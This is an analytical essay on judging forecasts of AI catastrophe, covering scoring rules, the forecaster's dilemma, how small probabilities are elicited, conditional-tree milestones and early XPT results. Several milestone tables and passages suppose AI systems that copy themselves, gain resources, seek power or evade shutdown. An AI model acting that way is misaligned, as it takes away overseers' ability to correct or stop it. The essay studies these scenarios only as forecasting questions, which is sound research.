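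Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They also use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. But nobody knows how to estimate the frequency of AI disasters from the frequency of small AI accidents.

Scoring can detect exaggeration of small risks, but detecting it in forecasts of coups and storms would help us judge AI forecasts only if the same habit affected both. It might, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of biological and nuclear risks. This could reflect a general habit of giving high numbers, which a test on other rare events might expose. It could equally reflect a considered view that the world is fragile,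 in which case the test would be less relevant.

### Choosing between the log and Brier scores

In the comparison of F and G, the Brier score needed fewer questions because it penalizes F less when something F thought very unlikely happens. This leniency is a serious defect for forecasts of catastrophes. Suppose that one of the 300 events does happen, and that B had given it a one-in-a-million chance. The Bayes factor is now about 500 in A's favor, and A also has the better total log score, −7.6 against B's −13.8. But B still has the better Brier score, with a total penalty of just under 1.00 against A's 1.01.

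The Brier score gives this result because it measures absolute distance, and one event in 300 is a frequency of 0.33 percent, which is closer to zero than to 1 percent. B needs only about 200 non-events to make up for the miss under the Brier score, but about 900 under the log score. For catastrophes, the ratio between the forecasts matters more than the distance, because a society that prepares for one disaster in a million years will be badly unprepared for one every three hundred.

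Karger and colleagues recommend the log score for existential risks for this reason, and because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who calls something impossible that then happens. Under the Brier score, the forecaster could make up for that mistake with other forecasts. The infinite penalty also makes the log score hard to use with coarse answers. In the study of nuclear proliferation, anyone who had rounded India's chances down to zero would have had an infinitely bad score, however good their other forecasts were.

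Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the lopsided penalties also inflate estimates, because a forecaster who is unsure of the true risk will report the high end of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be one in 10,000, one in 1,000 or one in 100. Under both proper scoring rules, they get the best expected score by reporting the mean, 0.37 percent, which is well above the median of 0.1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median may be closer to what we mean by a true belief. But the mean is the probability at which this forecaster should be willing to bet or buy insurance, so reporting it is not a distortion. Still, vague fears about high values can account for most of a reported estimate.

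Some scholars would penalize underestimates more than overestimates, since ignoring a real catastrophe is worse than preparing for an imaginary one. Karger and colleagues reject this because it would reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs, and because policymakers can account for the stakes after they receive honest forecasts. Their position seems right, especially for judging forecasters, because under a lopsided rule an evaluator could no longer tell whether a high number reflected the forecaster's belief or a reaction to the penalties.

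### Scoring only the disasters that happened

The public rarely judges forecasters on all their predictions. After a financial crash, people ask who predicted it, but they pay little attention to who predicted crashes that never came. The mathematician Jacob Bernoulli argued, in a book published in 1713 after his death, that even a foolish prediction can win praise if a rare event happens to confirm it.

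Management scholars Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that accurately predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), they derive this from a model of forecasting and report results consistent with it from two laboratory experiments and from professional forecasts collected by the Wall Street Journal. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, this happens because people who overreact to signals make more extreme predictions, and so correctly predict more of the extreme events.

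Suppose crashes come in 5 years out of 100. A careful analyst predicts a crash in two of those 100 years and is right once. An excitable one predicts a crash in 40 years chosen at random and can expect to catch two of the five. The careful analyst is wrong in 5 years and the excitable one in 41. Yet if the two types are equally common, two thirds of the analysts who predicted any given crash will be excitable. Daily Speculations, an investors' blog, objects that the field data cover only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005. That is a fair reason to doubt how large the effect is among professionals, but the logic does not depend on those data.

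*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that the problem also affects formal scoring. The researchers simulated 10,000 partly predictable outcomes with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part of each outcome. An "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution. An "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but always added 2.5 to the forecast. The researchers scored all three on every outcome, then on only the highest 5 percent. Lower numbers are better in the results below, and the log penalty is the log score with its sign reversed.

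| Forecaster | Squared error, all outcomes | Squared error, highest 5% | Log penalty, all outcomes | Log penalty, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases. This reversal disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because the perfect forecaster then predicts the extremes too. It is therefore most misleading in subjects like economics and earthquakes, where even the best forecasters can predict little.

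Real forecasts show the same pattern. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over the whole period, a model that allowed for changing volatility predicted growth in the current quarter better than a simple baseline, with a log penalty of 0.83 against 1.04. On the weakest tenth of quarters alone, the baseline did better, with 1.63 against 2.02. When the team scored only the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models absurdly appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

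If evaluators look up a forecaster's probability only after a disaster, the forecaster does best by always saying 100 percent. The incentive to overpredict can be strong. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. The same bias can arise without a disaster. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that checks its sales forecasts only on days when it runs out of strawberries, so even well-calibrated forecasts look too low.

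The bias is reversed for extinction, because anyone alive to score the forecasts will see that it hasn't happened, which always favors the lowest probability. Smaller AI disasters carry the danger that Lerch and colleagues describe. If an AI system killed thousands of people, those who had predicted it most loudly would gain a great deal of trust, and an evaluator would need to check how many other disasters they had predicted.

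Lerch and colleagues conclude that evaluators should score all the cases. Evaluators can also safely select questions by the forecasts people made beforehand. To test A and B on small risks, they can therefore score every event to which either forecaster gave less than 1 percent, including the events that didn't happen.

Statisticians have also designed proper scoring rules that put extra weight on extreme outcomes. These ranked the three simulated forecasters correctly, but in further simulations they did not consistently identify the better forecast more often than ordinary rules. The Neyman–Pearson lemma helps explain why. If one of two forecasts is the true distribution, no test can beat one based on the Bayes factor between them, which the ordinary log score already measures. When no outcome fell in the extreme region, the weighted rules also favored whichever forecast gave that region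 less probability, even when the other was closer to the truth.

### Getting people to state very small probabilities

All these calculations assume that a forecaster who says 0.1 percent means it, which the public survey accompanying the XPT gives reason to doubt. When asked for a percentage, 912 college graduates gave a median of 2 percent for extinction from AI by 2100. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

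However, the institute had changed the format and added examples at the same time. The odds question came with ten examples, including a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn becomes US president. These may have lowered answers more than the format did. A commenter on the announcement suggested giving the tiny examples as percentages and more ordinary ones as odds, which would help separate the two effects.

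The size of the drop looks surprising because people usually find "1 in X" more alarming than an equivalent figure. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that the "1 in X" format raised perceived risk by about 30 percentage points compared with a percentage, although the effect may weaken for risks below 0.1 percent. Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023) describe a similar bias between the equal risks "1 in 200" and "5 in 1,000". Savadori and Pighin (2025), in *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*, found that people rate "1 in X" ratios as easier to picture.

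These studies are mostly about how people read a probability, but the institute asked people to produce one. If 1 in 1,000 feels more worrying than 0.1 percent, someone with a fixed level of worry may give a smaller chance when answering in odds. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche forecasts in Scotland, participants sometimes gave lower estimates when they answered with a frequency, such as the number of slopes in 100, than with a percentage, which fits this idea. But all of these effects are far smaller than a factor of 600,000.

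People have trouble with very small numbers in any format. In *What Very Small Numbers Mean*, Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson asked participants to convert proportions below 1 percent between frequencies, decimals and displays of dots. Participants made errors in both perceiving and converting the quantities. Karger and colleagues add that people give too much weight to a tiny probability when a question draws attention to it, and otherwise ignore it.

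One proposed remedy is to break a catastrophe into a chain of steps, each likely enough to think about. A forecaster who gives each of three steps a 10 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gives the catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance without having to judge so small a number directly. But breaking up a question can change the answer. In experiments on the "unlikelihood effect", people judged an outcome less likely after seeing the probability of every path that leads to it. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalyzed the original data in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* and found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect.

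Another remedy is to fix the probability and ask the forecaster for a quantity, such as the pandemic death toll they think has only a 0.1 percent chance of being exceeded. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* asked people 36 questions in both forms and found that the quantity answers measured skill more consistently. Its fixed probabilities ranged only from 5 to 95 percent, so it did not test the range that matters for extinction.

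Until someone does, evaluators should at least compare forecasts made in the same format. The forecasts of the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts differ by a factor of eight, far less than the gap between the two versions of the public survey.

### Taleb against Tetlock

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, thinks tournaments are the wrong way to assess extreme risks. In 2022 he and his coauthors called the superforecasting program a "masquerade" because it used "sports-like" contests instead of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest events in a series. His main concern is fat-tailed quantities, such as deaths in wars and pandemics, where one event can outweigh all the others combined. A yes-or-no question on whether a war will kill more than 1,000 people treats a war that kills 2,000 the same as one that kills 200 million,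 so a forecaster could answer hundreds of such questions well and still have no idea about the event that matters most.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the program never had that goal. US intelligence agencies funded it to improve analysts' answers to questions that would soon resolve, and the organizers deliberately chose events that experts gave a 10 to 90 percent chance. On more than 400 such questions, the program's average Brier scores were 25 to 70 percent lower than those of its competitors and the control group.

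This defends the program well, but it weakens the case for trusting superforecasters on extinction. If nearly all the questions on which they earned the title were in that range, their record contains almost no evidence about whether they can tell a 0.38 percent risk from a 3 percent risk. Tetlock and colleagues concede much of this. They expect the benefits of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer, and say nobody knows how quickly.

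They also argue that Taleb needs probabilities. He accepts that some warnings of disaster are frivolous, and someone has to decide which. Without estimates, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to particle colliders. Tetlock tried to write a joint paper with Taleb in 2013, but the attempt failed partly because they disagreed on this point. Taleb wanted institutions that could withstand shocks nobody had predicted. Tetlock replied that such protection is very expensive, so governments have to choose which shocks to prepare for, and that choice depends on how likely each one is.

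Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the value of accuracy with rough curves based on tournament data. To catch half of the real threats, superforecasters would raise false alarms about 16 percent of the harmless ones, compared with about 31 percent for ordinary forecasters. But these curves describe fairly common events. If they still held when only one in 1,000 candidate threats was real, superforecasters would raise about 320 false alarms for each real threat they caught, compared with about 620 for ordinary forecasters. Superforecasters would raise far fewer false alarms, but most of their alarms would still be false.

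Taleb is right that a good record on ordinary questions does not validate an estimate of an extreme risk. But Tetlock is also right that people who refuse to give an estimate still judge the risk, without stating their judgment. Tetlock and colleagues think accurate forecasts of smaller events could give early warning of larger ones, as a naval skirmish might warn of a war between China and the United States. To use such forecasts, an evaluator has to know how strongly the smaller event is connected to the larger one.

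## Scoring intermediate milestones

Forecasters can state beforehand how a milestone would change their long-run estimate. For example, a forecaster might put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent, give some milestone a 35 percent chance of happening by 2030, and plan to raise the risk to 28 percent if it does. If the milestone doesn't happen, the forecaster should lower the risk to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28)/0.65, or about 15.7 percent, because the two possible later estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average out to today's 20 percent.

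A milestone helps an observer choose between two forecasters only if they disagree about its probability and it bears on the catastrophe. If both gave it a 60 percent chance, the Bayes factor between them is 1 whether or not it happens. If they disagree about something unrelated, such as next year's coffee harvest, the outcome will test their knowledge of coffee rather than of the catastrophe.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives an example of a nearly perfect milestone. Alice puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 percent and Bob puts it at 40 percent. Both think extinction is 90 percent likely if AI sets off explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1 percent likely otherwise. They disagree only about the chance of such growth, which Alice puts at 1 percent and Bob at 44 percent. By the end of 2030 they will know whether it happened, and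 will then agree almost completely about the risk of extinction.

### Two forecasters and one milestone

Suppose an observer trusts forecasters A and B equally. A puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and B at 0.12 percent, so the observer's blended estimate is about 10.1 percent. A gives a milestone a 60 percent chance and B gives it 20 percent. If the milestone occurs, the Bayes factor is 60/20, or 3, in A's favor. Trust in A rises from 50 to 75 percent, and the blended risk becomes 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 0.12, or 15.0 percent. If it doesn't occur, the factor is 80/40, or 2, in B's favor. Trust in A falls to 33 percent and the blended risk to 6.7 percent. Either result would shift trust more than survival to 2100, which would favor B by a factor of only 1.25.

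The forecasters may also revise their own estimates. If the milestone's occurrence would move A's estimate to 25 percent and B's to 0.2 percent, its absence should move them to 12.5 and 0.1 percent. The blended risk then rises to 18.8 percent if the milestone occurs and falls to 4.2 percent if it doesn't.

The weak point of this calculation is that it uses one level of trust for both parts of a long-run estimate:

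risk = (chance that powerful AI arrives by 2100) × (chance of catastrophe if it does)

The formula assumes that weaker AI could not cause the catastrophe. The figures for A and B are the final medians of the two sides in the 22-person project that followed the XPT. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked both sides how likely AI was to outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100. The worried group's median was 88 percent and the skeptics' was 90 percent. Dividing each side's median for catastrophe by its median for powerful AI gives a chance of catastrophe, once powerful AI exists, of about 22.7 percent for the worried group and 0.13 percent for the skeptics. Medians don't divide exactly like this, but the gap is too wide for that to matter, so almost all of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do.

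Now suppose that a milestone convinces everyone that powerful AI is certain to arrive. A's estimate rises to 22.7 percent, B's to 0.13 percent, and the blend to 11.4 percent. In the earlier calculation the blend rose to 15.0 percent, because the observer trusted A more about danger after A had been right about the milestone. That extra trust would be reasonable if the same insight lay behind both judgments. Otherwise, an evaluator should rate trust on capabilities and trust on danger separately, and change only the first after a pure capability milestone.

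### Measuring what a question is worth

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find the milestones that matter most by measuring each question's value of information. This is the amount by which a forecaster expects the answer to improve their log score on the final outcome. If the forecaster now puts the risk at *p* and would move to *q*, the expected improvement from that move is

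*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)].

The question's value is the average of *D* over its two possible answers, weighted by the probability the forecaster gives each. For the forecaster who would move from 20 percent to either 28 or 15.7 percent, *D* is 0.0184 for the rise and 0.0061 for the fall. The question's value is therefore 0.35 × 0.0184 + 0.65 × 0.0061, or 0.0104.

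That number is hard to interpret on its own, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the value of learning the final outcome, which is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). For this forecaster that value is 0.50, so the question is worth about 2.1 percent as much as learning the outcome. The division also makes forecasters with very different estimates comparable. Someone at 0.1 percent is already nearly certain, so learning the outcome would be worth only about a seventieth as much to them as to someone at 25 percent. They also can't expect to change their mind much. If they gave more than a 10 percent chance to a milestone that would raise their estimate to 1 percent, their present estimate would have to be above 0.1 percent.

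To collect candidate questions, the team interviewed 21 people with expertise in AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Participants gave their probability that AI would reduce the world's population below 5,000 by 2100. They then named events, each at least 10 percent likely, that would change this estimate a lot, usually working through three dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The institute calls the resulting chain of events, with a probability at each branch, a conditional tree. The team promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

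The team turned the interviews into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and then about 20 minutes on each of the 13 the team chose for closer study. Eleven experts worried about AI answered random subsets. The results below include two popular questions from forecasting sites for comparison.

| Milestone | By | Value to superforecasters | Value to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
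| AI kills over a million people and the world's response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI systems stop many people from voting, traveling or using their money | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
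| Heavy AI spending, hard alignment and little political attention to safety | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI is both highly capable and well aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| AI passes a strict Turing test (popular question) | 2030 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence (popular question) | 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |

Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. The values are averages, expressed as a share of the value of knowing the final outcome.

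For the superforecasters, nine of the thirteen questions from the interviews were more informative than any of the ten popular questions the team took from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market site. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average. So careful interviewing seems to produce better milestones. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast four of the best milestones, along with the risk of extinction if each one happens.

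The ranking is much less secure. The superforecasters' highest-rated question for 2030, about AI keeping people from voting or using their money, ranks first because of one respondent. That person gave the event a 0.5 percent chance but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. Half of their total risk therefore came from cases in which the event occurs (0.5 percent of 10 percent is 0.05 percent), and the question scored 25 percent of the maximum for them. For the other seven respondents, it averaged only about 0.5 percent. Without that one answer, the interview questions would be roughly six times as informative as the popular ones instead of nine times.

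Milestones may be more informative in combination. Seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of four top questions: the million deaths, the loss of access to voting and money, the pathogens and the power-seeking AI. At the time, their average estimate of the risk was 0.94 percent. It would be 10.7 times as high, or about 10 percent, if all four events happened, and would fall to about 0.3 percent if none did. So even skeptics can name a set of events that would bring them close to the worried experts' estimates, although they think it very unlikely that all of those events will occur.

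### Twenty-two people look for a decisive question

The project by Rosenberg and colleagues ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The institute released its report in 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the work in 2025. The eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the XPT. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field well. The institute initially found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Both groups estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

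The two sides held about 35 moderated one-hour video calls, in which participants had to summarize their opponent's view and look for questions that would change someone's mind. They and the organizers produced about 250 ideas. Participants then spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The highest final estimate among the skeptics was 2 percent and the lowest in the worried group was 2.4 percent, so the groups still did not overlap.

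Some of the questions and the median answers were:

| Milestone by 2030 | Chance (worried) | Chance (skeptics) | Worried group's risk, if yes / if no | Skeptics' risk, if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find AI that can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
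| XPT superforecasters' median for extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Declared war between major powers lasting a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US economy grows at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the rows need not add up as one person's answers would.

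The question most likely to bring the sides together was about dangerous capabilities, and METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would settle it. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that its answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5 percent. Each participant would learn somewhat more from the question that was most informative to them personally. For the median worried participant, that question would provide 5.3 percent as much information as knowing the final outcome, and for the median skeptic it would provide 9.5 percent.

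These figures measure how far the participants expect to change their minds, and a neutral observer could learn more. If testers found the dangerous capabilities, the Bayes factor would be 25 in the worried group's favor, which would raise the observer's confidence in that group from 50 to 96 percent. If they found nothing by the end of 2030, the factor would be 0.99/0.75, or 1.3, in the skeptics' favor, and confidence in the worried group would fall from 50 to 43 percent. Participants can't change their minds this much because they already give the other side's view almost no chance of being right. Someone whose overall estimate is 0.12 percent can't consistently give more than a 0.6 percent chance to the view that the risk is 20 percent, since 0.6 percent of 20 percent is already 0.12 percent.

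The groups differed little on questions about AI capabilities. The skeptics gave a higher chance than the worried group to AI solving novel mathematical problems, and a slightly higher one to a milestone in AI coding (70 percent against 65). An observer who applied the Bayes factor mechanically would therefore trust the skeptics more about extinction if AI solved such problems, which is absurd. The worried group expected faster progress in other areas, such as robotics, where it gave one milestone a 20 percent chance and the skeptics gave it 5 percent. But hardly any skeptics would have revised their estimates of catastrophe much after such a result.

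Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the remaining disagreement, since each side could summarize the other's best arguments. Some of it was about how hard it is to kill everybody. When the question changed from existential catastrophe to AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the two sides' median forecasts were 32 percent and 1 percent. The ratio between them fell from about 170 to 32, which is still very large.

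More of the gap came from different expectations about the decades after powerful AI arrives. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Nearly everyone expected powerful AI within the century, but the worried group gave a 43 percent chance to economic growth above 15 percent in some year before 2070, while the skeptics gave 2 percent. The disagreement about danger is partly about technology as well as society, because the skeptics also expect a long delay between AI that can do most intellectual work and AI that dominates the world. Later technical milestones could test that expectation.

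Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to general views of how the world works. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the fate of other species, many of which died out after more intelligent humans arrived, and they trusted long theoretical arguments more than the skeptics did. For each side, the most informative question for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The answer can't do much to settle who is right, because those people would need other evidence to change their minds.

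### Making forecasters honor their bets

A milestone can shift trust only if forecasters accept the result, and people whose predictions fail can usually find a reason to keep their beliefs. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes how experts on world politics explained away confident predictions that had failed. Some said they were merely "off on timing". Others said that the event had almost happened or that an unforeseeable shock had prevented it. The experts changed their minds much less than their own earlier probabilities required.

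Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought negotiate "Bayesian reputational bets" in advance. The stake is reputation, so the bets require no payment in 2100. Each side states how likely an outcome is if its view is right, and accepts that the result will change its credibility by the corresponding Bayes factor. If A and B had made such a bet on the milestone to which they gave 60 and 20 percent, B would have agreed beforehand that reaching it should triple the odds favoring A over B.

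Tetlock and colleagues propose "Lakatosian scorecards" to give the schools a reason to honor these bets. They are named after Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who accepted that scientists protect their theories from awkward results, but asked whether the changes they made led to new predictions that came true. On a scorecard in this spirit, a school that explained a failed prediction would have to state what new predictions followed from its explanation. It would lose standing if it kept adding explanations that led to no new predictions.

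Forecasts for more than one date can help test the excuse that a milestone is only late. Suppose A had given the milestone a 60 percent chance by 2030 and an 80 percent chance by 2033. If it hasn't happened by 2030, A's forecasts imply a 50 percent chance (0.20/0.40) that it will happen in the next three years. A can fairly say that it is only late, but the 2033 forecast provides a test of that claim. Without that forecast, A could postpone the date indefinitely. If B had given 20 percent by 2030 and 30 percent by 2033, the Bayes factor in B's favor would be 2 after 2030 (0.80/0.40) and, if the milestone still hadn't happened, 3.5 after 2033 (0.70/0.20).

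Forecasters who miss sometimes have a valid excuse. The event they predicted may have nearly happened, and a forecaster who gives events a 60 percent chance should expect to miss four times in ten. Tetlock and colleagues therefore rescored their nuclear forecasts under other plausible histories. But if evaluators accept close calls for one side, they have to look for them on the other side too, or the side that did worse will always be able to explain away its misses.

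There is little evidence yet on whether bets and scorecards would change behavior. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scientists who had run joint studies with their opponents whether either side had shifted its beliefs. About 34 percent of responses described a shift, 24 percent described none, and 41 percent called the matter complicated. One scientist objected that scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant to science. The scientists surveyed had new data, so forecasters who have only a disputed milestone will probably concede even less.

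### When nobody agrees whether the milestone happened

Critics object that many milestones are too ambiguous to settle anything. In the question about dangerous capabilities, for example, one criterion was much harder to meet than the others, as a reader noted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the project. Meeting it would require the work of a team of human engineers for the largest models, which run on specialized hardware. Two forecasters could expect the same AI but give different probabilities because they imagined different tests.

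The participants' answers suggest that this is a problem. The worried group gave the dangerous-capabilities milestone 40 percent when they had ten minutes and 25 percent when they had an hour and slightly different wording. Their answers about two increasingly deadly AI accidents varied even more. In the quick version, such accidents would have raised the group's estimate of catastrophe to 37 percent, but in the longer version they would have lowered it from about 23 percent to 17 percent. One participant called their own numbers for another milestone "essentially meaningless" because so much depended on who was judging.

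People may also interpret a question according to what they already believe. A worried forecaster asked about an AI that resists shutdown may picture a system that defies governments, while a skeptic may picture an incident that only technically meets the definition. Their estimates of the risk if it happens can both be honest but will be about different events. People can also interpret long-range definitions differently. Another reader asked the Forecasting Research Institute whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people deferred to AI advisers that served their interests. Different answers to that question could explain part of the 405-year gap between the two sides' dates.

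Ambiguity weakens the evidence from a milestone most when one side has given it a very low probability. Suppose judges get the answer wrong one time in ten, in either direction. For the milestone to which A and B gave 60 and 20 percent, the chance of a "yes" verdict becomes 58 percent under A's view and 26 percent under B's, and the Bayes factor falls from 3 to 2.2. For the dangerous-capabilities milestone, at 25 and 1 percent, the chances become 30 and 10.8 percent, and the factor falls from 25 to 2.8. The surprising result loses most of its apparent weight because, under B's view, a "yes" verdict is now more likely to be mistaken than correct.

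Careful wording can reduce the error. Tetlock and colleagues apply a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. McCaslin and colleagues had their question writers think of cases in which each draft would resolve wrongly, and sent finished questions back to the people they had interviewed. If a dispute remains, evaluators can score the forecasts both ways and see whether the ranking changes. These remedies make milestones usable, but precise wording may not capture what worried an expert. One who says that a large accident would change their mind, for example, has to accept a threshold such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

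### Test scores and real-world effects

Another objection is that the easiest milestones to score are results on standard AI tests, known as benchmarks, which are a poor guide to what AI does in the world. A model can do well on exam questions without changing how companies work, and even changes in how companies work don't necessarily bring a catastrophe closer. Popular forecasting questions share this bias toward AI progress over harm. McCaslin and colleagues classified 48 percent of the topics in these questions as being about faster AI progress and only 7 percent as being about harm, compared with 36 and 20 percent in the questions from their interviews.

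Evaluators could instead ask about real effects, as the superforecasters' highest-rated questions mostly do. But the most informative of those questions was about a disaster with more than a million deaths, and an evaluator would like to know whom to trust before that happens. Milestones that arrive early tend to be far removed from catastrophe, while those close to it arrive late or are catastrophes themselves. This is probably the main reason for the shortage of good proxies that Karger and colleagues describe.

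Tests of dangerous behavior partly solve this problem. The skeptics doubted theoretical arguments that AI would seek power, but said a demonstration that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown would raise their median estimate tenfold, to 1 percent. None of them drew nearly as strong a connection from coding or mathematics. Such a demonstration still covers only part of the second factor, because an AI that can evade shutdown may have no reason to harm anyone, and people may stop it if it tries.

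Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasts of even well-chosen milestones can be used to judge whom to trust about extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they note that XPT participants rarely used quantitative models, least of all when judging what would follow once powerful AI existed. If forecasts for 2030 and 2100 come from different kinds of guesswork, accuracy on the first is no reason to trust the second. This objection is strongest against benchmark scores and weaker where a forecaster has written down beforehand why a milestone would change the risk, because the result then tests a step in the argument as well as the forecaster's general skill.

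## How AI-risk forecasters have done on milestones so far

The XPT is the most direct test of this doubt, because its participants forecast near-term events and estimated long-term risks during the same few months of 2022. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published its first scores in 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The resolved questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

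### The first 38 questions

AI progress surprised both groups. Language models did much better than participants expected on MATH, a set of competition problems, on MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects, and on QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long passages. In July 2025 AI systems also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. The groups had given these outcomes the following probabilities:

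| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Bayes factor for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four results clearly aren't independent. All four depended on how quickly language models improved after 2022, and anyone who had learned the MATH result in advance would have raised their forecasts for the rest. Multiplying the four factors, which gives about 65 in the experts' favor, therefore overstates the evidence. Treated as one surprise, the results favor the experts by a factor of about 3, which would raise an observer's confidence in them from 50 to 75 percent. The experts didn't really foresee the results either, since they gave them an average probability of only 24.6 percent.

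In climate technology, domain experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but this made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The AI experts' advantage may therefore come partly from a general tendency among specialists to expect fast progress in their own field, which turned out to be right in AI.

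Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and the rules do well on both. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

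### How strong a link could the XPT have missed?

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on these questions with their estimates of long-term risk. Every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower risk estimates than the least accurate quarter.

A finding of no correlation in a sample this small doesn't rule out a weak one. If the calculation included all 169 participants, a measured correlation of zero has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.15 (the margin is roughly 1.96/√166). With that sample, a true correlation of 0.2 would reach statistical significance about three times in four, and one of 0.1 only about one time in four.

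Luck weakens the test further, because a score on 38 questions or fewer is a noisy measure of skill. If luck accounts for half the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and risk estimates would appear in the data as about 0.14 (0.2 × √0.5), and the test would miss it more than half the time.

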